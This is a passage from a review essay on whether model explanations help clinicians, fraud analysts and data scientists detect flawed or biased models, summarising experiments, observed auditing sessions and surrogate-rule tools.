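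Their survey lists proposed remedies for overtrust, including showing people examples of failures, the system's past performance, and what it cannot do. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits beside it and pairing it with another kind of explanation that covers what it leaves out. A general warning is unlikely to be enough, since the law students had one. A more specific note on the surrogate could have stated that the program had deliberately left race and gender out of its rules, and that the model might still use them.

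## Experiments with clinicians and fraud analysts

Clinicians and fraud analysts often use a model that someone else has approved, and their job is to judge individual patients or payments, not the model. An explanation of a flawed model's output could still prevent harm if the clinician sees that the model used the wrong evidence and ignores the output. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

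### Biased models in a survey of hospital staff

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations give this protection. Their participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, with a median age of 34. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they took an online survey about patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide.

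The survey had nine vignettes, each describing a patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause. The first two vignettes had no model estimates and served as a baseline. The next six included a model's estimate for each disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with these estimates and 231 to see the estimates alone. The last included advice from an imaginary colleague.

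In three of the six vignettes with a model, all the estimates came from a standard model. In the other three, the estimate for one disease came from a model with a planted flaw. The trial's registry entry, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three such flaws, of which each clinician met only one:

- a high likelihood of pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over;
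- a high likelihood of heart failure for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more;
- a high likelihood of COPD whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

The standard model's heat maps highlighted parts of the lung that doctors consider relevant. To create the pneumonia flaw, the team trained a model to predict age and presented its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. Its maps highlighted bone outside the lungs, because bone density is a clue to age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these maps obviously wrong and expected participants to notice and stop relying on the model.

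| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat maps | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heat maps | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have lowered accuracy slightly or recovered more than half of what the biased models took away. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were with no model. The maps' apparent benefit with the standard model is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals for the gains without maps (2.9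 points) and with them (4.4 points) overlap for about two-thirds of their length.

Most of the loss without heat maps came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom the clinician correctly judges not to have it. This fits the planted flaws, which all made the model report disease too often. Clinicians followed the model in diagnosing disease in patients who didn't have it, and the heat maps did little to prevent these errors.

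### Why an odd heat map did not help

The accuracy figures don't show why the maps failed. Jabbour's account is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. In practice, the clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the model is using the wrong evidence, discard its estimate, and then diagnose the patient without being influenced by it.

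Doctors can judge a model's logic to some extent when asked about the model. In Han and colleagues' experiment, doctors rated models much lower when an X-ray heat map highlighted the wrong area. But some of those doctors read X-rays for a living. Jabbour's team studied the clinicians who make treatment decisions, and lists this as a limitation because others might understand the explanations better.

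A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not why. Someone who sees a highlighted spine has to guess that the model was estimating age from bone density. Otherwise, they may think the model's judgement is sound and the map is just inaccurate.

Discarding the estimate does not settle the diagnosis either. A bad reason for predicting pneumonia is not evidence that the patient is free of it, and an 80-year-old in respiratory failure may well have it. The clinician has to fall back on her own reading of the case, and clinicians' own readings were wrong about a quarter of the time at baseline. Once a model has suggested pneumonia, a cough or a faint shadow may look like confirmation. (This is a plausible account, but the experiment did not test it.)

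The clinicians also had little evidence that the model was biased. They saw six vignettes with three estimates each, and at most three of those 18 estimates came from the biased model. The other 15 gave them no reason to distrust it.

### Advice worded as a recommendation or as a flag

If clinicians follow a flawed model regardless of what the heat map shows, a designer could try to make the model's output less persuasive. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tried this by changing the output's wording. Between May and December 2021, they recruited 438 clinicians by emailing hospital staff in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists.

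Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose for each one whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

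One group in each population received no advice from a model. The others received advice from two versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that the researchers had trained further. The biased version was much more likely to suggest calling the police for African American and Muslim men. About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to produce this bias. Some participants saw a recommendation to call the police, and others saw a flag for "risk of violence".

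The clinicians' results in the table are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African American men.

| Odds of calling the police | No model | Biased model, recommendation | Biased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American compared with white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
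| Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Model suggested police compared with model did not | – | 2.82 | 0.87 |

Clinicians showed no significant bias without a model. Both clinicians and non-experts showed significant bias when given the biased recommendations (1.55 and 1.72), but neither group did when given flags. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement.

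The evidence is weaker for race, where the clinicians' confidence intervals with recommendations (1.06 to 2.25) and with flags (0.76 to 1.65) overlap so much that the wording may have made little difference. It is much stronger for following the model's advice, where the intervals (1.81 to 4.40 and 0.57 to 1.33) don't overlap. There is also some doubt about the unbiased baseline, because the summaries stated race outright, and the researchers acknowledge that a name, voice or photo might have brought out prejudices that a plain statement did not.

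Flags seem to protect people partly by making them rely on the model less. With the unbiased model, changing a recommendation to a flag lowered the odds ratio for following its advice from 2.74 to 1.57 among clinicians, and from 2.87 to 1.18 among non-experts. Relying on the model less helps if it is flawed but loses some of its benefit if it is sound. Neither wording shows which kind of model people have, so someone still has to examine the model itself.

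### The evidence from medical imaging up to late 2025

Both experiments predate the newest models, but later work on heat maps has often reached similar results. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. Of these studies, 23 appeared in 2025, and 37 used feature attribution, mostly heat maps. The median number of clinicians per study was ten.

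The reviewers rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, meaning that their methods were unlikely to distort the result. They scored each study against five criteria for its type of design, then lowered the rating of small studies. Any study with fewer than ten clinicians counted as high risk, regardless of its design. The count of eight therefore partly reflects how hard it is to recruit doctors, and the reviewers call the size limits "somewhat arbitrary". A low-risk study may also lack relevant participants. The largest of the eight had 118 participants but did not use experts.

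In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three successive conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The improvement from the prediction was significant, but the further 0.8 points from the heat map were not. When the heat map led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

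Ud Din and colleagues count this experiment among the 23 of 34 studies in which explanations had a positive effect on decisions, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. Nearly all of that rise came from the prediction. Some of the other 22 positive results may also have come mostly from predictions, so 23 out of 34 probably overstates how often explanations help. Comparing a whole system with no model can show that the system is useful, but a study needs a comparison with the prediction alone to measure what the explanation adds.

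Other studies in the review also found little benefit from heat maps. In another low-risk study, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they used a COVID-19 model with GradCAM heat maps on real chest X-rays. In a third, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. Of the 33 studies that measured trust, 24 reported an increase. An explanation that raises trust without helping clinicians reject wrong predictions could make a flawed model more dangerous.

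The reviewers also describe two experiments outside the 51 they reviewed. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect advice, with or without numerical information. In the other, eye-tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. This suggests that some clinicians never examine an odd heat map closely enough to become suspicious of it.

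Results were better for explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. In one study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved both their accuracy and the match between their trust and the model's reliability. The results are promising, but by the reviewers' rules neither study was large enough to count as low risk. Both also tested whether clinicians handle individual cases better, which they could do without learning which features the model uses.

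### The same fraud analysts, with different results

The design of an experiment can change its conclusion, even with the right experts and real cases. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to judge card payments at a large online shop. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new payments from the same shop and dataset.

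The shop's model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves payments below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the rest, so the experiments included only payments the model was unsure about. The explanations listed the six features that contributed most to the score, as calculated by LIME or one of two methods designed for tree models, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter.

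| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50%, by resampling | 15%, the actual share |
| Main measure | Accuracy and related error rates | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Analysts' choices | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or pass to a senior analyst |
| Payments per display | 200 to 300 | 500 |
| Fake explanations for comparison | No | Yes |

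Amarasinghe and colleagues report that analysts in the 2021 study worked faster but much less accurately when they saw the model's score, and that explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. In the later study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, while explanations slowed them down and did not significantly improve their decisions.

The new main measure treats a missed fraud as worse than a blocked customer. Using the researchers' estimates of what each mistake costs the shop, it works out as:

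share of revenue lost = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

The researchers use 4 because they value a satisfied customer at the current sale plus three times that amount in future sales. Blocking a legitimate payment costs only 0.8 times its value, because many customers pay another way or come back later.

If 15 of 100 payments of $100 each are fraudulent, an analyst who approves eight frauds and blocks ten legitimate payments is 82% accurate and loses 9.4% of the possible revenue. An analyst who approves three frauds and blocks 15 legitimate payments is also 82% accurate but loses only 6.2%. An analyst who approves every payment is 85% accurate but loses 13.2%.

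The analysts' actual results were:

| Display | Accuracy | Share of fraud caught | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
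| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

LIME had the highest accuracy and the greatest loss of revenue, although neither differed significantly from the score alone. Analysts caught about ten percentage points less fraud with the three real methods than with the score alone. But 500 payments include only about 75 frauds, so the difference is about eight cases and may be due to chance.

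The last two rows cover fake explanations. One listed features at random, and the other listed true but useless facts, such as the last digit of the card number. Analysts rated the information much worse when they saw these, but did not pass more payments to a senior analyst. With LIME, they felt sure of their decision 36% of the time, compared with 24% with the score alone. Their decisions were no better, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the explanations helped.

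Neither the analysts who saw fake explanations nor the clinicians who saw odd heat maps changed course. The analysts were right to keep using the fraud score, because it came from the same working model throughout. The clinicians' heat maps, however, were a sign of a flawed model.

The change of measure can't fully explain why the two fraud studies disagree, because their accuracy results disagree too. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the share of fraud mattered. Analysts who expect fraud to be rare may approve too many payments when half of them are fraudulent, and a display that makes them more cautious would then raise their accuracy. Other differences could have contributed, including the option to pass a payment on and the analysts' experience of the earlier experiment.

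The 2024 result deserves more weight because the task was closer to the analysts' real work, but it comes from only three people. The displays also came in a fixed order, with the payment details first, then the score, then the explanations. Practice may therefore explain some of the time the score appeared to save, but not why analysts were slower with the explanations, which came last.

### Deciding a case and judging a model

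All these experiments measured how well professionals made decisions about a patient, a caller or a payment. The hospital's reviewer needs different evidence because they have to make a decision about the model itself.

In an invented example, a model reports pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. A doctor on the ward sees its output for three such patients, two of whom have pneumonia. The model is right about two and wrong about one, which could also happen with a sound model. A reviewer has records of 1,000 past patients with confirmed diagnoses, including 120 people over 80 whom the model wrongly reported as having pneumonia. If the reviewer broke the results down by age, one row of the table would show the flaw.

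The hotline experiment has the same structure. Each participant saw eight calls and never saw the same call twice with only the man's race changed, so even an attentive clinician could not have established that the model treated African American men differently. The researchers could detect the effect on decisions because they pooled the answers of about 90 clinicians who had read the biased recommendations.

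Clinicians who miss a model's errors on a ward might still judge the model well if they saw its results by subgroup and had time to consider them. Jabbour's participants knew that age alone doesn't establish pneumonia, but this knowledge didn't protect them from the model's errors while they were diagnosing individual patients. The experiment doesn't show that they would have approved the model after seeing how it treated everyone over 80. Because clinicians can overlook such errors during diagnosis, a hospital also can't assume that its front-line staff will catch whatever its reviewer misses.

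Doing well on cases doesn't prove that someone understands the model. A doctor who diagnoses heart failure correctly despite the model's biased estimate may have suspected the model or simply trusted the laboratory results, and her diagnosis would be the same in both cases. To find out, researchers could ask her after the last case what she thinks the model relies on and whether the hospital should keep using it.

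More experience might narrow the gap between the two kinds of judgement, but only if people learn which decisions were wrong. The fraud analysts said in interviews that they normally get regular feedback on their performance and on particular mistakes, which the experiment did not provide. With that feedback, an analyst might notice over several months that the model keeps failing on one kind of payment. None of the 51 studies in the 2026 review followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learn when to trust a model.

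## Observed sessions with auditing tools

To judge a model as a whole, a reviewer has to look across many cases and keep deciding what to check next. Researchers can study this process by asking people to think aloud as they use an auditing tool. A recording of the session may show that a reviewer noticed an odd chart, thought of a harmless reason for it and moved on, whereas an experiment would record only that she approved the model.

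Most of these studies involve fewer than 20 people and have no comparison group without the tool, so they are poor evidence of how often a tool leads people to the right verdict. The researcher running the session may also unintentionally prompt participants.

### A spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model trained on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had first interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work, and built six such problems into the data or the questions.

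One problem was a spurious correlation. Developers often replace missing values with the average. The team imitated a careless version of this by changing the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. The model learned to associate being 38 with a high income, and its predictions jumped at that age.

Each participant used one of two tools, chosen at random. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the curves' values. Readers can inspect these curves directly, so they don't need a second model that approximates the first. The other five used SHAP to examine a model made of many small decision trees. Both models were about 90% accurate, and both tools could rank the features, chart one feature's effect across all cases and explain a single case. Before answering questions, participants could explore everything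 in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results.

| Problem | How the researchers introduced it | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed age to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal workers three labels that mean the same thing | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
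| Out-of-date data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model from explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average. This overstates how much the charts helped, because a data scientist could recognise the last two problems from general knowledge, and most did. The first four problems affected what the charts showed, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 possible cases.

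Participants had help even with that result, because the researchers named the affected features in their questions, for example by asking about the relationship between age and income. The researchers also gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests. Someone who had to find the spike without a hint would probably do worse.

The recordings help explain why so many people missed the fault in the data. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest effect on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. The test confirmed that the pattern was in the data, but because the data was faulty, the agreement couldn't show whether the pattern was real.

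Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular. One didn't fully understand the SHAP values but assumed that a widely used tool would show them for a good reason. Others misjudged how much each feature contributed because they didn't notice that the charts had different scales. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7.

By contrast, two people made little use of the tools. One complained that the tool gave a visualisation without an interpretation. The other became sceptical after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores, and wanted to recheck every earlier answer. That was a sensible reaction to a chart they couldn't read.

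### A survey with false explanations

Kaur and colleagues followed the sessions with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. The survey used the same data, models and tools, but participants saw prepared results instead of working in a notebook. About half saw the real explanations. For the others, the researchers rearranged the feature names so the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa.

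People who saw the false explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the real ones, but they were about as willing to deploy it. Few in either group mentioned any suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Across all groups, 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment, 14.2% gave a neutral one, and about two-thirds gave a favourable one.

Some participants made up stories to fit what they saw. One person shown false explanations reasoned that someone with a college education, a full-time job and a civilian spouse would earn more, "which makes actual sense". Others relied on the performance figures and their own experience of similar numbers.

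Many also misunderstood the charts. When asked what the score in a single-case explanation represented, 5.6% described it accurately, 16.4% were partly accurate, 23.4% repeated the label on the axis, and 54.6% did not understand it. A common mistake was confusing the scores with the model's predictions or the correct answers.

People who used the GAM read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP and found the work less demanding. This is some evidence in favor of models that people can read directly, although the two groups also examined different models. Rich Caruana, one of the study's co-authors, had earlier worked on such models for health care.

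More experienced participants tended to be less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues describe the link between experience and lower confidence in the model as strong, but the correlation was −0.27, so experience accounted for only about 7% of the variation in confidence. But one participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the false explanations.

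Everyone's data contained the planted problems, so the survey can't show how much more readily people would have approved a sound model. It still shows that doubts about a model don't always change the final decision, much as the planted-flaw experiments did.

### Eighteen people and an intern's bird classifier

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave people a wider choice of explanations and recorded which ones they used together. Each of the 18 participants took over an imaginary intern's model, a neural network that sorted photos of birds into ten species. They had an hour to decide whether the company could deploy it and, if not, what to fix. All had experience with machine learning, but six had built an image model no more than once.

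The researchers chose the photos so that the network would learn the wrong features or too few features. Every gila woodpecker in the training photos appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did. Some of the test photos had no cactus, so this shortcut caused visible errors. Water was a cue for the hooded merganser, but the test photos for this species resembled the training photos, and the network still gave the right answers. For pine grosbeaks, the network learned the red of the males, although the females are yellow.

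The tool, a prototype built for the study, had five main parts:

- a table of right and wrong answers for each species;
- photos with SmoothGrad heat maps;
- lists of features that the model appeared to use, in words;
- a search page for photos and explanations;
- a reference page on what an expert would look for in each species.

To make the lists, crowd workers named what the heat maps highlighted, and software counted how often each named feature occurred with each output. For example, if the maps highlight a cactus in 20 of 100 photos and the model is right about five of those 20, the tool reports that the model uses "cactus" in 20% of photos and is right in 25% of those cases.

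About two-thirds of the participants found bugs. They got one point for a bug and a suitable repair, or half a point for a bug alone. The average score was 3.5 and the highest was seven. People with experience of image models generally found more bugs, but three of the most experienced found fewer than two because they didn't want to look for bugs in the features a model uses.

People had some help in reaching these scores. After letting them explore freely, the researchers discussed four failures with them. The researchers found that people who were stuck could identify bugs after hearing how others had used the explanations. Since nobody worked without the tool, the scores don't show how many bugs it helped people find. The findings do suggest that a short guide to using the explanations might help a reviewer as much as another kind of explanation would.

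### From suspicion to hypothesis to test

One error in the bird study shows how a participant could get from an odd result to an explanation. The model had classified a single American goldfinch, a yellow bird, as a pine grosbeak. Balayn and colleagues describe the reasoning and the tool in enough detail to follow the main steps:

1. The table of answers shows one goldfinch in the cell for pine grosbeaks. This gives the participant something to suspect.
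2. She clicks on the cell and gets four columns of photos with heat maps. They contain goldfinches and grosbeaks that the model got right, goldfinches that it called grosbeaks, and grosbeaks that it called goldfinches.
3. The lists of features show that the model generally uses red to recognise grosbeaks. She forms the hypothesis that it takes red as the sign of a grosbeak, whatever the bird looks like otherwise.
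4. She returns to the goldfinch photo and sees that its brightness has given part of the image a red colour, which fits the hypothesis.
5. She looks for other errors that the hypothesis would explain. Female grosbeaks are yellow, and the model often confuses them with goldfinches.

Neither kind of explanation would have been enough alone. The lists didn't include brightness, and one photo couldn't show that the model relied on red in general. Some people started with the photos and then checked the lists, while others did the reverse.

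The fifth step is stronger evidence than the fourth because it involves using the hypothesis to predict errors in other photos. But no step involves changing a bird's colour to see whether the model's output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays. The bird tool couldn't edit photos. Its search page could find existing photos with or without a feature, but only half the participants used it.

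The lists and photos both relied on heat maps, so they weren't independent evidence. A misleading map could produce a misleading list that matched it. Only two of the 18 participants asked how the software calculated the maps. Four questioned whether the named features were the ones the model had used, since a crowd worker might write "wing" when the model had responded to the wing's colour or texture.

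Many participants stopped before they had properly tested a hypothesis, or even formed one, most often because the model's answer was correct. They concentrated on species with many errors and seldom thought to check the others unless the researchers prompted them. They could therefore overlook flaws that led to correct answers, such as the model's use of water to recognise mergansers. Some found such flaws by accident when they compared an error with photos the model had got right. Others found them by reading the lists of features for all ten species and noticing words such as "water" or "branch".

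The same habit led some people to wrongly assume that the features highlighted in the heat maps were good if the model had classified the photo correctly and bad if it hadn't. A model can classify a photo correctly using an irrelevant feature, and it can also get the species wrong even when it uses the right part of the bird.

Another participant settled on a theory that was too broad. After a few photos, they decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species, and then looked at more photos that seemed to confirm it. They never worked out which colours caused trouble for which species, and they didn't look for other bugs. Since colour differed between most of the species, almost any photo could seem to fit the theory.

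People also mostly compared two species at a time. A feature that separates two species may matter little when the model chooses among ten. One participant realised this but worried that every repair would cause a new error elsewhere, and benefited little from the tool.

Information about birds helped participants only when they remembered to look it up. Two participants correctly worked out that the model had missed a difference in body colour between two woodpeckers. But they did not open the reference page for grosbeaks and goldfinches, where they would have learned that male and female grosbeaks have different colours. A bird expert would already have known this. A participant who worked on medical images said they would use the search page to find known background cues in X-rays, such as part of a pacemaker. That would work well for a cue the radiologist already suspects.

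### Testing a description of a subgroup

Unlike the researchers in the bird study, who planted the bugs themselves, a hospital's reviewer doesn't know which bugs a model has, so after she describes where it seems to fail, she needs to check the description on other cases. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked 180 descriptions that 15 people wrote while using subgroup tools.

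The tools were two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, which search for groups of similar images that a model often gets wrong. They don't need labels such as "snow" or "night", so they can find groups that nobody thought to define. The groups come without names, so a person has to work out what the images in each one have in common.

The model detected objects in everyday photos. Participants saw a group of 20 images in which the model had often failed to detect a particular object, and described where they thought it did badly. For comparison, they also saw random sets of the model's errors. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description and calculated a gap:

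gap = (accuracy on images of the object in general) − (accuracy on images that fit the description)

A description counts as correct if the model's success rate on the cases described is lower than its general success rate by more than a chosen threshold, such as 20 percentage points. If a model detects 70% of stop signs in general but only 33% of those in snow, the gap is 37 points and "stop signs in snow" is a correct description.

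Participants wrote correct descriptions more often with the two algorithms than with a random selection of errors. This is stronger evidence than most observed sessions can provide, because the study made a comparison and checked the participants' answers.

The number of images in a group that fitted a description did not predict whether the description was correct. For example, a hypothetical model misses 300 of 1,000 stop signs. The sky is visible in 900 of the photos, and the model misses 270 of the signs in those. An algorithm groups together 20 missed signs, all with sky behind them. The description "stop signs with sky behind them" fits all 20 images, but sky is common among the errors because it is common in all the photos. The model detects 70% of signs with sky behind them, the same as its overall rate.

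Earlier evaluations had often treated a group as useful if people could find one description that fit most of its images. Johnson and colleagues' result is a good reason not to rely on that measure. If 20 misread X-rays all showed a chest tube, the hospital's reviewer would have reason to check other patients with tubes, but not yet evidence that the model fails more often on them than on other patients.

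Different people also often described the same group differently. One reviewer might label a set of missed stop signs "snow", while another writes "signs seen from far away". Both could be right, or one feature might just tend to occur with the other. If two reviewers describe a group separately and then test both descriptions, they are less likely to settle on whichever idea came first.

The test takes some work when nobody has labelled the feature. The researchers found matching photos with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a piece of text, and then checked the results by hand. They used up to 40 matching photos for each description. If the classifier labels half of 40 photos correctly, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so some of the individual verdicts may be wrong. A reviewer could test a hypothesis about age on thousands of cases because hospital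 records already include patients' ages, but to test one about chest tubes, someone would have to look for the tubes in the images.

One of the two algorithms, PlaneSpot, came from earlier work by Gregory Plumb, a co-author of the study. The comparison with random errors and the use of new images make this connection less of a concern than if the study had only asked people whether they liked the tool.

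### What people do with a surrogate

Experts who tried FINCH (2025), a tool for explaining single cases, found it useful but wanted global, quantitative evidence before judging whether a model was trustworthy. A surrogate is one way to explain the whole model. Three tools display surrogates in different ways, and the people who tried them asked for different improvements.

| Tool | What it displays | Who tried it | What some of them asked for |
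|---|---|---|---|
| RuleMatrix (2018) | A grid of rules, with each rule's fidelity and the classifier's errors | 9 people, including 6 computer science graduate students | A way to search for a rule |
| SuRE (2022) | A tree of rules with one column for each feature, and two text lists | 24 students; 7 practitioners from a bank | A way to set their own thresholds |
| DeforestVis (2023) | Many one-question trees, with the weight of each | 5 people with 5 to 7 years' experience of machine learning | Hints on where to look first; a comparison with the actual data |

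Ming and colleagues tested whether people could read RuleMatrix. The participants had a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes to explore, then answered questions about a neural network that predicted diabetes. For example, they had to find the rule that covered the most patients, or the one under which the network was most likely to be wrong. For every type of question, at least 16 of the 18 answers were right.

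This is good evidence that people can learn to read the grid quickly, but it doesn't show that they can use it to judge a model, because nobody had to find a flaw or decide whether to use the network. No doctors took part, although they are among the tool's intended users. The paper's example of a medical student called Mary using RuleMatrix to examine a cancer classifier is hypothetical.

In another demonstration, Ming and colleagues used the rules to find 62 patients for whom the diabetes network was only 56% accurate, compared with 79% for all the training patients. Someone who knows the tool well can find a weak subgroup this way, but a doctor seeing it for the first time might not think of the same sequence of filters.

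Yuan and colleagues tested SuRE in two stages. First, 24 students answered ten questions about its tree of rules, and each question received at least 22 correct answers. Seven practitioners from a bank then spent 90 to 120 minutes with the tool, including training and an interview. They were asked to think aloud while examining a classifier that predicted which loan applicants would default, and to report on how it behaved.

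The researchers sorted 53 of the users' questions into seven types. Twenty-one questions were about how features and outputs were connected, such as which features were common among applicants predicted to default. Only three were about why the classifier made errors. This may be partly because the task was to describe the classifier, not to approve or reject it. SuRE was also less helpful for questions about errors, because its rules imitate the classifier's outputs, whether right or wrong.

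The practitioners almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once, although SuRE displayed longer rules. In an audit, a reviewer can easily consider a rule that a pneumonia classifier behaves oddly for patients over 80. If the rule covers only patients over 80 whose X-rays came from a portable scanner in the emergency department, it has three conditions, and the reviewer may read it without thinking through what it means. A study of seven people can't establish a general limit, but it gives designers a reason to test long rules with readers before relying on them.

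Practitioners with a strong background in the field started from hunches and looked for rules that would confirm or contradict them, while the others followed whatever stood out on the screen. A test with students may therefore not show which questions a loan expert would ask or which features she would take for granted.

Several practitioners wanted to change a threshold in a rule to see whether the prediction would change. For example, if a rule applied to people with an unpaid balance above a certain amount, they wanted to try a different amount. SuRE couldn't do this, and Yuan and colleagues had not expected people to ask for it so often. Two RuleMatrix participants had wanted to search for rules for a similar reason, to check their own hypotheses.

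Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023), in *DeforestVis*, responded to both findings. Their surrogate consists of decision stumps, which are trees with only one question, such as whether a patient's glucose level is above a threshold. The program adds the stumps one at a time and gives more attention to cases that the earlier ones got wrong. Each stump then has a vote, and its weight depends on its error rate:

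weight = log((1 − error rate) / error rate)

With natural logarithms, a stump that disagrees with the classifier in 10% of cases has a weight of 2.2, one that disagrees in 40% has a weight of 0.4, and one that disagrees in half has a weight of 0. In the team's demonstration with cancer data, 11 stumps matched all of the classifier's outputs, and three matched more than 97%.

Each stump tests only one condition, so a reader can take in one condition at a time, but some kinds of logic are lost. A stump that tests for asthma gives the same vote for every patient with asthma. A set of stumps therefore cannot represent a classifier that treats asthma as a sign of low risk in older patients and high risk in younger ones.

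Five experts tried DeforestVis in online interviews of about 90 minutes. They watched a presentation of the tool and a worked example, then explored data on heart disease. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues report that all five were impressed, but two mentioned a steep learning curve. One suggested that subject experts would find it easier to change a rule for a whole feature than to adjust separate stumps. Another wanted to compare the patterns in the surrogate model with the actual data before trusting the model. Two recommended that a model developer and a subject expert use the tool together. None of the five was a clinician, so the study didn't test such a pairing.

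The designers of all three surrogate tools ran these evaluations themselves, as Balayn and colleagues did with their prototype. This is normal for research on new software, but participants may be polite to people who have just shown them their work, and designers choose the data and the tasks. Praise from five people after a guided demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a tool would help the hospital. The points that confused them are more informative, because neither the participants nor the designers had much reason to exaggerate them.

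DeforestVis lets users move a threshold and shows which cases would then fall on the other side. This changes the surrogate but not the original classifier. In the paper's example, the change would take effect because a hospital analyst intends to replace the classifier with the edited surrogate. A reviewer who must approve the original classifier, however, has to change the age in a patient's record and run the classifier again to find out whether it would treat the patient differently at 79 than at 80.

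## Interviews and surveys: what users ask for before they decide

People in the observed sessions asked for changes to the tool they were using, such as a threshold they could move. An interviewer can ask the more basic question of what someone would want to know before relying on a classifier at all.

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the network's strengths and limitations, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and its "subjective point-of-view". They compared this to getting a second opinion from a colleague, where it helps to know the colleague's standards and how well they match one's own.

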